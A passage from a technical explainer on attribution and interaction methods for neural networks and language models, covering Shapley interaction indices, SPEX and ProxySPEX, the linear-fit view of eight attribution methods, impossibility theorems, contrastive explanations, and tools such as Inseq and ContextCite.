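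The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice between the two Shapley indices. With a zero embedding, both indices did little better than chance. Replacing a bracket with one of the other type, round or square, gave almost perfect results. To see why, suppose the output is 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Changing one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and changing its partner too makes it valid again, so the pairwise difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, changing both leaves the string invalid, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

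We can infer from a known rule only how a network treats real symbols. The bracket networks were never trained on a zero embedding, so their response to one need not follow the rule. The poor scores in the first column may accurately reflect that response and still be useless for finding the rule.

Jumelet and Zuidema also tested a natural-language model, a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. They limited the sentences to 14 tokens so that they could calculate both indices over all coalitions. They then ranked each word's interactions with the other words and checked how high the word it depends on grammatically came. This time the Shapley indices did best with the zero embedding, scoring 0.746 and 0.741, compared with 0.668 and 0.708 with padding, which Singhvi and colleagues used. A baseline that fails on one network can evidently work well on another,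 so success on an artificial language is weak evidence for using the same settings on a language model. The grammatical test is also less certain, because it may be useful for RoBERTa to combine words that a parser doesn't link.

### SPEX: searching without trying every group

Computing either Shapley index over every group of parts becomes impractical beyond about 20 parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles longer inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Later results support this assumption. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs with minimal error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero.

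SPEX describes the value function with Fourier coefficients:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of parts in both S and T) · F(T)

Each coefficient F(T) belongs to a group T. It is added to the sum if the coalition keeps an even number of that group's parts and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. For "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty group, 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "good" and −1 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the same −4 as before. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to Möbius coefficients because small errors in the model's outputs stay small, and simple formulas can then convert the results into either Shapley index.

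The search has four steps:

1. The program masks the text in carefully chosen patterns and records the model's outputs. A Fourier transform of these outputs yields sums of coefficients, sorted into 256 bins. It does this with three different sortings.
2. Most coefficients are close to zero, so many bins contain only one large coefficient.
3. To find out which group that coefficient belongs to, the program repeats the measurements after switching a fixed set of words between kept and masked in every pattern. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. After several such switches, the sequence of signs identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
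4. The program subtracts the coefficient from the bins that contain it in all three sortings. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, and the search continues.

The number of model runs SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the input length. With 256 bins, it used 27,648 runs for inputs of 37 to 92 parts and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts. A thousand words form more than eight trillion groups of five, so SPEX needs far fewer runs than testing each group would. For very short texts, testing every coalition takes fewer runs than SPEX does. A text of 11 words has only 2,048 coalitions, while SPEX uses 16,128 runs.

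Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that a summary reproduces when words or sentences are masked at random. A value of 1 is a perfect match. They used film reviews and two sets of questions about written passages:

| Task and input length | Additive | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
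| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | too many pairs | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many pairs | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many pairs | 0.63 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | too many pairs | 0.48 |

The gain was largest for short HotpotQA inputs, where answering a question requires combining facts from different articles. It was small for the longer DROP passages.

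### ProxySPEX and its successors

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number by about a factor of ten using a second regularity. When a group of words had one of the strongest coefficients, the groups formed by leaving out one of its words usually did too. This held for more than 80% of these smaller groups in a test on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images.

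ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted decision trees to predict its outputs. A decision tree splits first on one word and then on others, so it builds larger interactions from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the strongest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. For a review of 256 words, the tests used 4,096 to 16,384 model runs. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, an additive regression that sets many scores to zero.

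The method reports the interactions it finds in the trees, so if the trees predict the model badly, the explanation does not describe the model accurately. The trees did poorly in a simulation with strong interactions among five inputs but none among smaller subsets of those inputs.

ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. It also trains trees, but it calculates their interaction indices with a much faster algorithm and can then estimate a correction from the difference between the trees and the network. Across 54 datasets it had lower error than ProxySPEX, the previous leader for small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, the leader for large ones. The correction is noisy. It helps with pairs in small and medium-sized inputs but can make the scores for larger groups worse, and the researchers recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. Most texts have more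 parts than that, so for them ProxySHAP still depends on how well the trees imitate the network.

### Faithfulness against readability

The R² figures overstate what a typical user gains. Random masking removes about half the words, which leaves a review very different from the text the user wants explained. The evidence is also narrow, with three datasets for SPEX and four for ProxySPEX. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) call for tests on at least dozens of tasks and name SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some of their criteria. Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

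Interactions can be hard to read even when there are few scores. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX kept about 82 coefficients on average, while an additive summary can have a score for every word. But a Fourier coefficient for five words has no everyday meaning, and converting it into Möbius coefficients spreads it over 31 groups of those words. Both research teams list the difficulty of reading interactions as a limitation.

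A few strong interactions can still be informative. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX found the double negative. In another test, Llama 3.2 3B answered a trick version of the trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet" in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking explanation.

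Additive scores may be enough for other purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. An additive method that searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500. ProxySPEX might have done better with more evaluations, since 500 is only a tenth of its original budget for such a search.

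A program can also use the interactions to pick out important words, so that the user only has to read a list. Butler and colleagues searched ProxySPEX's coefficients for the set of words or other input parts whose removal would change the output most. Removing that set changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts with the highest LASSO scores.

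## What a linear summary can and cannot tell about the network

Most attributions give one number per input part and leave out interaction scores. These numbers amount to a linear model of the network, because they imply how the output will change when the parts change. The model's predictions are accurate for some changes and badly wrong for others, depending on how the method computes the numbers.

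### Eight methods as fits of a linear model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods each fit a linear model g to the network f. Each method finds the g with the smallest average mismatch with f over a set of altered inputs, called the neighbourhood. The methods differ in their neighbourhood and in the loss they use to measure the mismatch.

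LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this openly. It removes random sets of parts from the input, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a regression to the outputs, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. C-LIME adds random noise to the input instead of removing parts. For the other six methods, the fit is less obvious:

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
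|---|---|---|
| LIME | random parts removed, similar copies count more | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random parts removed, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one part removed | change in output |
| C-LIME | x plus noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
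| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a number close to 1 | slopes |

The table assumes a baseline of zero, so removing a part means setting it to zero.

The average that SmoothGrad computes is also a linear fit. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, but the network's slopes vary from one noisy copy of the input to the next. The fixed slope with the smallest average squared difference from these varying slopes is their mean, which is the SmoothGrad score. Integrated Gradients works the same way, with slopes taken along the line from zero to x. C-LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs instead of its slopes, but with enough samples it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad.

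DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't belong in the table because they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, whereas a fit depends only on the function. Saliency doesn't belong there either, because it takes the absolute value of each slope and so can never recover a negative weight. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, two image methods, citing evidence that their scores can be independent of the model.

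### Two lines through one point

The choice of neighbourhood matters even for f(x) = x² at x = 1. The plain gradient there is 2, the slope of the tangent y = 2x − 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between the baseline, 0, and the input, 1. The average is 1, the slope of the line y = x that joins the function's values at those two points.

| x | x² | Tangent | Line from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
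| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Both lines are exact at x = 1. Elsewhere, the tangent is closer to the curve when x is above 0.5, and the line from the baseline is closer when x is below 0.5. The tangent better approximates the effect of a small change from x = 1, while the line from the baseline accounts for the rise from 0 to 1.

No straight line fits the curve y = x² everywhere. Between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest maximum error is x − 1/8, which is wrong by 1/8 at both ends and in the middle. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Let D be the smallest maximum error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a method's linear model matches the network in one neighbourhood of an input, its maximum error is at least D in some other neighbourhood of that input.

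The proof uses the input at which the method's linear model has its largest error. That error is at least D, because every linear model has a largest error of at least D. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that point. For the tangent to x² at x = 1, with inputs limited to the range from 0 to 1, the worst point is 0 and the error there is 1.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may extend to inputs that nobody would ask about, and because D is close to zero for a nearly linear network.

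Every coalition of words in "not good" is reasonable to ask about. The next table compares the actual scores with the predictions of three linear models. The last model is a simplified LIME that weights all four rows equally.

| Words kept | Actual score | Occlusion | KernelSHAP | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| "good" | +3 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
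| none | 0 | +4 | 0 | +1 |

Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing either word but is wrong by 4 about removing both. KernelSHAP matches the full phrase and the empty text but is wrong by 2 about each word alone. A fit that weights all four rows equally is wrong by 1 on each. No additive summary can have an error below 1 on every row, because the interaction of −4 means that the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 4.

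### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues found that methods often rank the same input parts differently, and they named this conflict the disagreement problem. Han, a co-author of that study, and colleagues add that practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and relied on rules of thumb such as personal preference.

Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from their using different neighbourhoods of the input, but two methods can disagree even about a linear model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the plain gradient gives 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 3 and 10. The ranking reverses because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each variable, while gradient times input measures how much each variable contributes to the output.

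Han and colleagues used small networks to test the effect of the neighbourhood. Some predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and others predicted whether borrowers would fall behind on payments. For 100 test cases, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how far the prediction moved, since a good method should give low scores to features that hardly matter. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

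A deletion test therefore favours methods that fit their linear summary to inputs with parts deleted. A method that scores worse on this test may still be the best at predicting how small changes to the input affect the output.

Han and colleagues instead propose choosing methods that recover the network's weights when the network is itself linear. On continuous data, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass this test. The other five methods fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. The test favors sensitivity over contributions, since someone who wants contributions would want the weight multiplied by the input. Integrated Gradients would pass if it left out the multiplication by the input, but it would then lose completeness.

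The more convincing objection to removing parts of a continuous input is that on/off tests can miss any behaviour between the two settings. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 both with the input and without it, so occlusion gives x a score of 0, even though the output falls steeply as x rises through 1.

They consider none of the eight methods suitable for inputs that take many separate values. A word in a sentence is such an input if the question is what would happen if another word replaced it. They suggest fitting a new linear model to inputs with those replacements. If the question is only how the word's presence affects the output, the methods that remove parts are appropriate.

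### The impossibility theorems

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open that a method might fail only far from the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can fail right next to it. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises when this input increases slightly" and "the output falls". Their main theorem has four conditions:

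- The method satisfies completeness.
- If the model is a sum of functions of one input each, the method scores each input as if its own function were the whole model.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The user can't rule out any model that has one of the two behaviours near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

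Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule's guaranteed probability of detecting a rising output is p, its guaranteed probability of detecting a falling output is at most 1 − p. A user who ignored the scores and answered "rising" with probability p and "falling" otherwise would have guarantees at least as good.

An input can have a positive attribution whether increasing it would raise or lower the output. For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −2, and raising x to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.77.

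Functions that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions. The function x + max(0, 3 − 11x) equals f for every x above about 0.27, but its value at the baseline is 3. Its attribution at x = 1 is therefore 1 − 3 = −2, even though its output rises with x there just as f does. The general proof relies on the fact that a flexible model can keep its behaviour near the input and change elsewhere to give the attribution any value.

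The plain gradient distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that we can always use it to determine whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. The gradient fails for larger changes, as the tangent to x² did.

A guarantee has to hold for every model, so one awkward pair of models can defeat it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages over a family of simple models. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. This share depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline of 0.8, much closer to the input, it falls to about 2%.

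The theorem requires an input that varies continuously, so it does not directly cover words that are either kept or removed. Interactions can still mislead the reader in a similar way. The Shapley value of "good" in "not good" is +1, so a reader might expect deleting the word to lower the score, but deleting it raises the score from −2 to −1.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and shellfish) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution could predict both which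 direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method was close to random guessing.

The image results are probably of little use for judging larger parts of an input, because each feature was a single pixel. The program that estimated Shapley values blocked out groups of pixels, so its scores did not correspond to these single-pixel features. Integrated Gradients used only 20 steps, which may have added numerical error. None of the datasets contained language or sound.

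It is also fair to object that the test concerns small changes, which neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients with a distant baseline is meant to measure. But people do read the scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that a rule had no effect on patients' relative risk in the trial. A near-zero score can also occur when positive and negative effects cancel out.

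### Asking the network directly

A user can answer a specific enough question by running the network on altered inputs. For example, one extra run gives an exact answer to whether the network would still classify a review as negative without the word "dull". For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first.

Questions about a whole range of changes take more work. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output, for example, the user can try random changes to the watermark and conclude that it matters if any of them changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes if the output can never change by more than the input does. For ten pixels and changes of up to 5%, about 20,000 tries give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect larger than 1%, with no false alarms.

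The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach suits narrow questions. It also needs a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the tests could miss an effect that occurs between tested points. The impossibility theorem still applies to Shapley values and Integrated Gradients even with this limit.

Direct testing also requires the user to know what to test. An attribution can help the user choose which of a thousand words to try, and a wrong choice wastes only a few runs of the network.

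### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation reveals about a network's general behaviour. They start with all the functions the network might be computing, keep those that agree with its prediction for one input, and then use the explanation to rule out some of these. They call the explanation informative only if this last step leaves a less complex set of functions.

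Their measure of complexity is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Each of several random data points is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The Rademacher complexity of the set is how well its best-fitting function matches these labels on average, so a high value means that the set's functions can behave in almost any way.

If the network is linear, the gradient is highly informative, because the gradient and output at one input determine the whole function. The gradient is not informative at all if the network could be any differentiable function. Bending the function that best fits the random labels in a tiny region around the input can make its slope there match the explanation without changing how well it fits the labels, as long as the region contains no labelled points. Even functions that stay very close to a straight line cause this problem if they can have small, steep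 wiggles, because the gradient is then the slope of the wiggle rather than of the line.

Shapley values draw on outputs from a much larger region, but they have the same weakness. Günther and colleagues consider the interventional version for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A random point from continuous data almost never shares one, so a deep enough tree can fit any random labels and still produce the required scores.

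The result holds even for models that add up functions of one input each, if each function can be a deep tree. Shapley values give the exact contribution of every input in such a model, but they can still be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. For example, if an income of 30,000 contributes 2, we can't infer the contribution of an income of 31,000, because the function can jump anywhere in between.

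Explanations become informative when the user knows that the function is simple. For Shapley values, a limit on the depth of the trees is enough. For gradients, the slope must be bounded and must not change too quickly.

A developer can also supply a guarantee with the explanation. For x² at x = 1, the gradient alone does not limit what the output at 1.1 could be. Suppose the developer guarantees that, within 0.5 of the input, the slope changes by no more than 2 for each unit of x. The output at 1.1 must then lie between 1.19 and 1.21. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a guarantee are informative for any differentiable function whose slope has a known limit. They doubt that current explanations are suitable for audits or for legal duties to explain decisions unless they come with such guarantees. They do not show how to calculate the guarantee, which is likely to be difficult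 for a large network.

Günther and colleagues set up their analysis for tabular data, but the proofs cover any input made of real numbers, including images. Waveforms and spectrograms nearly meet the same conditions. Text fits less well, because the proofs assume data spread continuously over a region, whereas real sentences produce a scattered set of embeddings. They did not study particular kinds of data. They expect that Integrated Gradients might behave differently from a plain gradient, since its path covers a larger region.

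Their definition only classifies an explanation as informative or not. Any reduction in complexity, however small, counts as informative, so an informative explanation may not be useful. They say the next step is to measure the amount of information.

### Typical networks and worst cases

These theorems cover every function a type of network could compute, but training produces only some of those functions. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may create structure that helps attribution, so they ran experiments. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that are accurate even though their slopes change slowly. Gradients are informative for networks of this kind.

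Researchers therefore need to measure how well a linear summary works for a trained network. In tests by Kang and colleagues, additive summaries were far more accurate for short film reviews than for questions that require combining facts. Those tests used random masking, so anyone interested in another kind of change would need to measure the error again.

### Training a model to support attribution

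Developers can also change the network to suit the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the training data must have included alterations of that kind. Gradients can fail the first condition because ordinary training does not ensure that a network is nearly linear over the changes a user cares about. Shapley values and occlusion can fail the second because the training data may not have included inputs with parts missing.

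The company's diffusion model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition because it trains on masked text. A token's score is the drop in the output when a mask replaces that token. Madsen and colleagues had already used masking for this purpose in 2024, but only when fine-tuning existing models.

Steerling-8B has a layer that represents concepts such as "sports" or "formal tone". The score for each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so an additive summary is exact at this last step. However, the strength of each concept still depends nonlinearly on the input words.

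Guide Labs reports that the concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters and that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These self-reported figures suggest a modest loss in performance, but they do not measure whether the attributions are faithful.

Training with masks makes a model's outputs for altered texts more trustworthy, but it doesn't remove interactions between words. If such a model gave "not good" and its parts the same scores as in the earlier example, the sum of the effects of masking each word would still differ from the effect of masking both.

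## Attribution in language models

To apply any of these methods to a language model, a user has to choose which units of text to score, what to put in place of a removed unit, and which part of the output to explain. These choices can change the scores even when the model and the method stay the same.

### Tokens, words and larger units

The smallest unit is the token, but a token is often a piece of a word that means little alone. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Explanation", which a model may read as "Expl" and "anation". A program then has to merge the two tokens' scores to get one for the word. If the scores are +0.4 and −0.3, their sum is 0.1, while their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.5. The sum preserves completeness but lets opposite effects cancel. The norm avoids this cancellation and shows how strongly the model responds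 to the word, but it loses the direction of the effect.

Scores for units larger than tokens can be easier to act on. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides a programmer's prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task, a rule about upper and lower case, and a definition of vowels. Scoring each token separately would spread the attribution thinly over such a prompt. If a whole requirement scores close to zero, either the model ignored it or the code would have met it anyway, and the developer can check which. SyntaxSHAP, an earlier method, uses grammar to form the units, so that "descending order" enters or leaves a coalition as one phrase.

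The size of the removed unit also affects how easily the model can compensate for its absence. The model can often predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but it may not be able to recover the information in a missing sentence unless another passage repeats it.

### What replaces a missing word

Deleting a word shortens the text and moves every later word forward. The remaining sentence may be ungrammatical, or it may be fluent but mean something else. Replacing the word with a padding token keeps the other words in position, but padding rarely appears in the middle of a sentence during training. A mask token also keeps them in position, and models like BERT have learned to treat it as a gap to fill. A sampled replacement keeps the text fluent but adds its own meaning.

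The invented sentiment model from earlier sections shows how much this can matter. It scores "not good" at −2, "good" at +3 and "very good" at +5. The contribution of "not" is the score of the phrase minus the score after the replacement:

| What replaces "not" | Score after replacement | Contribution of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +3 | −5 |
| "very" | +5 | −7 |
| a sampled word: "very" 80% of the time, "not" again 20% | +3.6 on average | −5.6 |

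In trained models, the effect of the replacement varies. Whether a method worked at all on Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket networks depended on the replacement, but the replacement made little difference for BERTAgent.

### What to explain when a model writes

A text generator produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the text generated so far. A full attribution is therefore a table with a column for each generated token and a row for each input token, including generated tokens that serve as inputs to later ones.

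Sarti and colleagues show such a table for a translation of "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. The model wrote "zijn" ("his") instead of "haar" ("her"). In the column for "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03 and "her" scored 0.21, which doesn't explain the mistake, since "her" ought to favour "haar". The model had already written "leraar", the masculine word for teacher, which scored 0.13. That word is a possible cause of the mistake, and an attribution limited to the English sentence would have missed it.

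To explain a whole answer, a user can start from its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(answer) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

If an attribution method is linear in the output, a prompt word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens. Summing leaves fewer scores to read, but a prompt word that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely can have a total near zero.

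Some services return only text, without probabilities. TokenSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues describe, removes tokens from the prompt, has the model write a new answer and measures how similar that answer is to the original. The similarity measure compares which words the answers contain and gives rare words more weight, so "The transfer is safe" and "The transfer is not safe" would score as similar despite their opposite meanings. A model that samples its answers may also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds noise to the scores.

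Vitale and colleagues' own method, FeatureSHAP, applies Shapley values to larger parts of the prompt and uses similarity measures suited to the task. They tested it by adding irrelevant text to prompts, after checking that the addition didn't change the output. FeatureSHAP gave this text negligible scores and did better than both random scoring and scoring by a language model. However, the test covers only one kind of error, and the methods it was compared with were weak. In a survey, 37 professionals found the explanations meaningful, which is stronger evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

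### Naming the alternative

A language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens, so asking why it chose a particular word is too broad a question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking".

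Yin and Neubig therefore name a foil, an alternative that the model did not choose, and attribute the difference between the two outputs. If q is the logit of a word, meaning its score before the softmax, the contrastive version of gradient times input is

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂[q(barking) − q(crying)] / ∂xᵢ

The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in Yin and Neubig's example:

| Input word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" over "crying" | "barking" over "walking" |
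|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| you | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the foil is "crying", "from" drops out because it supports both verbs equally, and "stop" drops out because people want to stop both barking and crying, which leaves only "dog". When the foil is "walking", "dog" drops out and "stop" remains. In a real model, the scores would rarely cancel exactly.

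Subtracting one column from another works for gradient times input and for deletion, because both are linear in the output. It doesn't work for methods that give only the size of a slope. Slopes of +2 and −2 have the same size, so subtracting the sizes gives 0, although the slope of the difference is 4. For these methods, the subtraction has to come before taking the size.

The logit difference also has a simple meaning. The softmax divides every word's term by the same total, which cancels in a ratio, so

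q(barking) − q(crying) = log [p(barking) / p(crying)]

The rest of the vocabulary has no influence on this quantity. A difference between two probabilities lacks this property.

### How much contrast helps

Researchers have used grammar to check attributions since at least 2018, when Poerner and colleagues tested whether methods found the word that determines a verb's form. They also mixed sentences from different documents and checked whether the top-scored word came from the right document. Their networks were recurrent and convolutional, so their ranking of methods may not apply to transformers.

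Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The evidence for the right choice is "Katherine". They ranked the input words by score, took 1 divided by the rank of the first correct word, and averaged the result, so 1 means that a correct word always came first. These are some of their figures for GPT-2:

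| Method | "Katherine … herself" | Verb agreement with a distracting noun | "this mouse", not "this mice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.718 | 0.494 | 0.437 |
| Gradient times input | 0.468 | 0.369 | 0.984 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.791 | 0.631 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.764 | 0.434 | 0.628 |
| Contrastive deletion | 0.964 | 0.502 | 0.352 |

Contrast helped in the first two columns and hurt in the last. In "this mouse", the evidence comes right before the predicted word, where ordinary gradient times input tends to put its highest score. Its 0.984 in that column may therefore reflect position more than grammar. This doesn't explain the poor contrastive scores, one of which was worse than random. Across all twelve sentence types, contrast generally helped more when the evidence was farther from the predicted word.

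The explanations helped people only slightly. In 4,000 trials, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With explanations based on deletion, contrast raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. The overall gain from contrast was only just statistically significant. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, the students did little better than chance, even with contrastive explanations (52.3%).

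### Inseq

Inseq is a free Python library that computes these tables for text generators. The user chooses a model, a method, an output to explain and a way of merging token scores. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes version 0.6.0, which includes Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and occlusion, and can contrast two continuations of different lengths. This version also runs on models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits, which need less memory. According to the *Tools and Tutorials* page of ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, the library has been downloaded over 25,000 times.

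In their 2023 paper, Sarti and colleagues used it to study gender bias in translation from Turkish, whose pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model translated 49 sentences of the form "O is a teacher", each with a different occupation, and used "she" in only five. They then tested whether occupations with a more uneven split between men and women in US labour statistics had higher scores. The rank correlation was statistically significant for plain gradients (0.25) and gradient times input (0.22), but not for Integrated Gradients (0.09). The evidence that the model relied more on stereotyped occupations thus depended on the attribution method.

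The difference between the model's probabilities for "she" and "he", a simpler measurement than attribution, had a correlation of −0.44 with the share of women in the occupation. This was stronger than any correlation for the attributions. The probabilities were enough to tell whether the model is biased. Attribution is more useful for finding which word the bias comes from.

Inseq can also check whether a model used background documents. It first compares the model's predictions with and without the documents to find the generated tokens that depend on them, then attributes those tokens contrastively. In one example, a small model answered a question about Hawaii, and the documents had little influence on the answer itself. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the fact, so they asked again without the documents, and it still answered correctly.

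### ContextCite

Many assistants answer from documents that they have just retrieved. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish the passages that support an answer from those that caused it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, no passage supports the claim, but the misread sentence caused it. ContextCite looks for causes. It usually treats each sentence as an input part and works as follows:

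1. The program deletes a random half of the sentences, on average, and repeats this with new random choices, for example 32 times.
2. For each shortened context, it computes the probability p that the model would write the original statement, and converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. It fits a linear model to the log-odds. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, the penalised regression that served as a comparison for ProxySPEX:

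minimise Σₖ [gₖ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvₖᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here gₖ is the log-odds in run k, and vₖᵢ is 1 if that run kept sentence i and 0 otherwise. In one example about Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the program used 32 runs. Without the penalty λ, many sets of weights would fit the 32 results exactly. The penalty favours sets with mostly zero weights, which is reasonable if only a few sentences matter. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and their effects were roughly additive.

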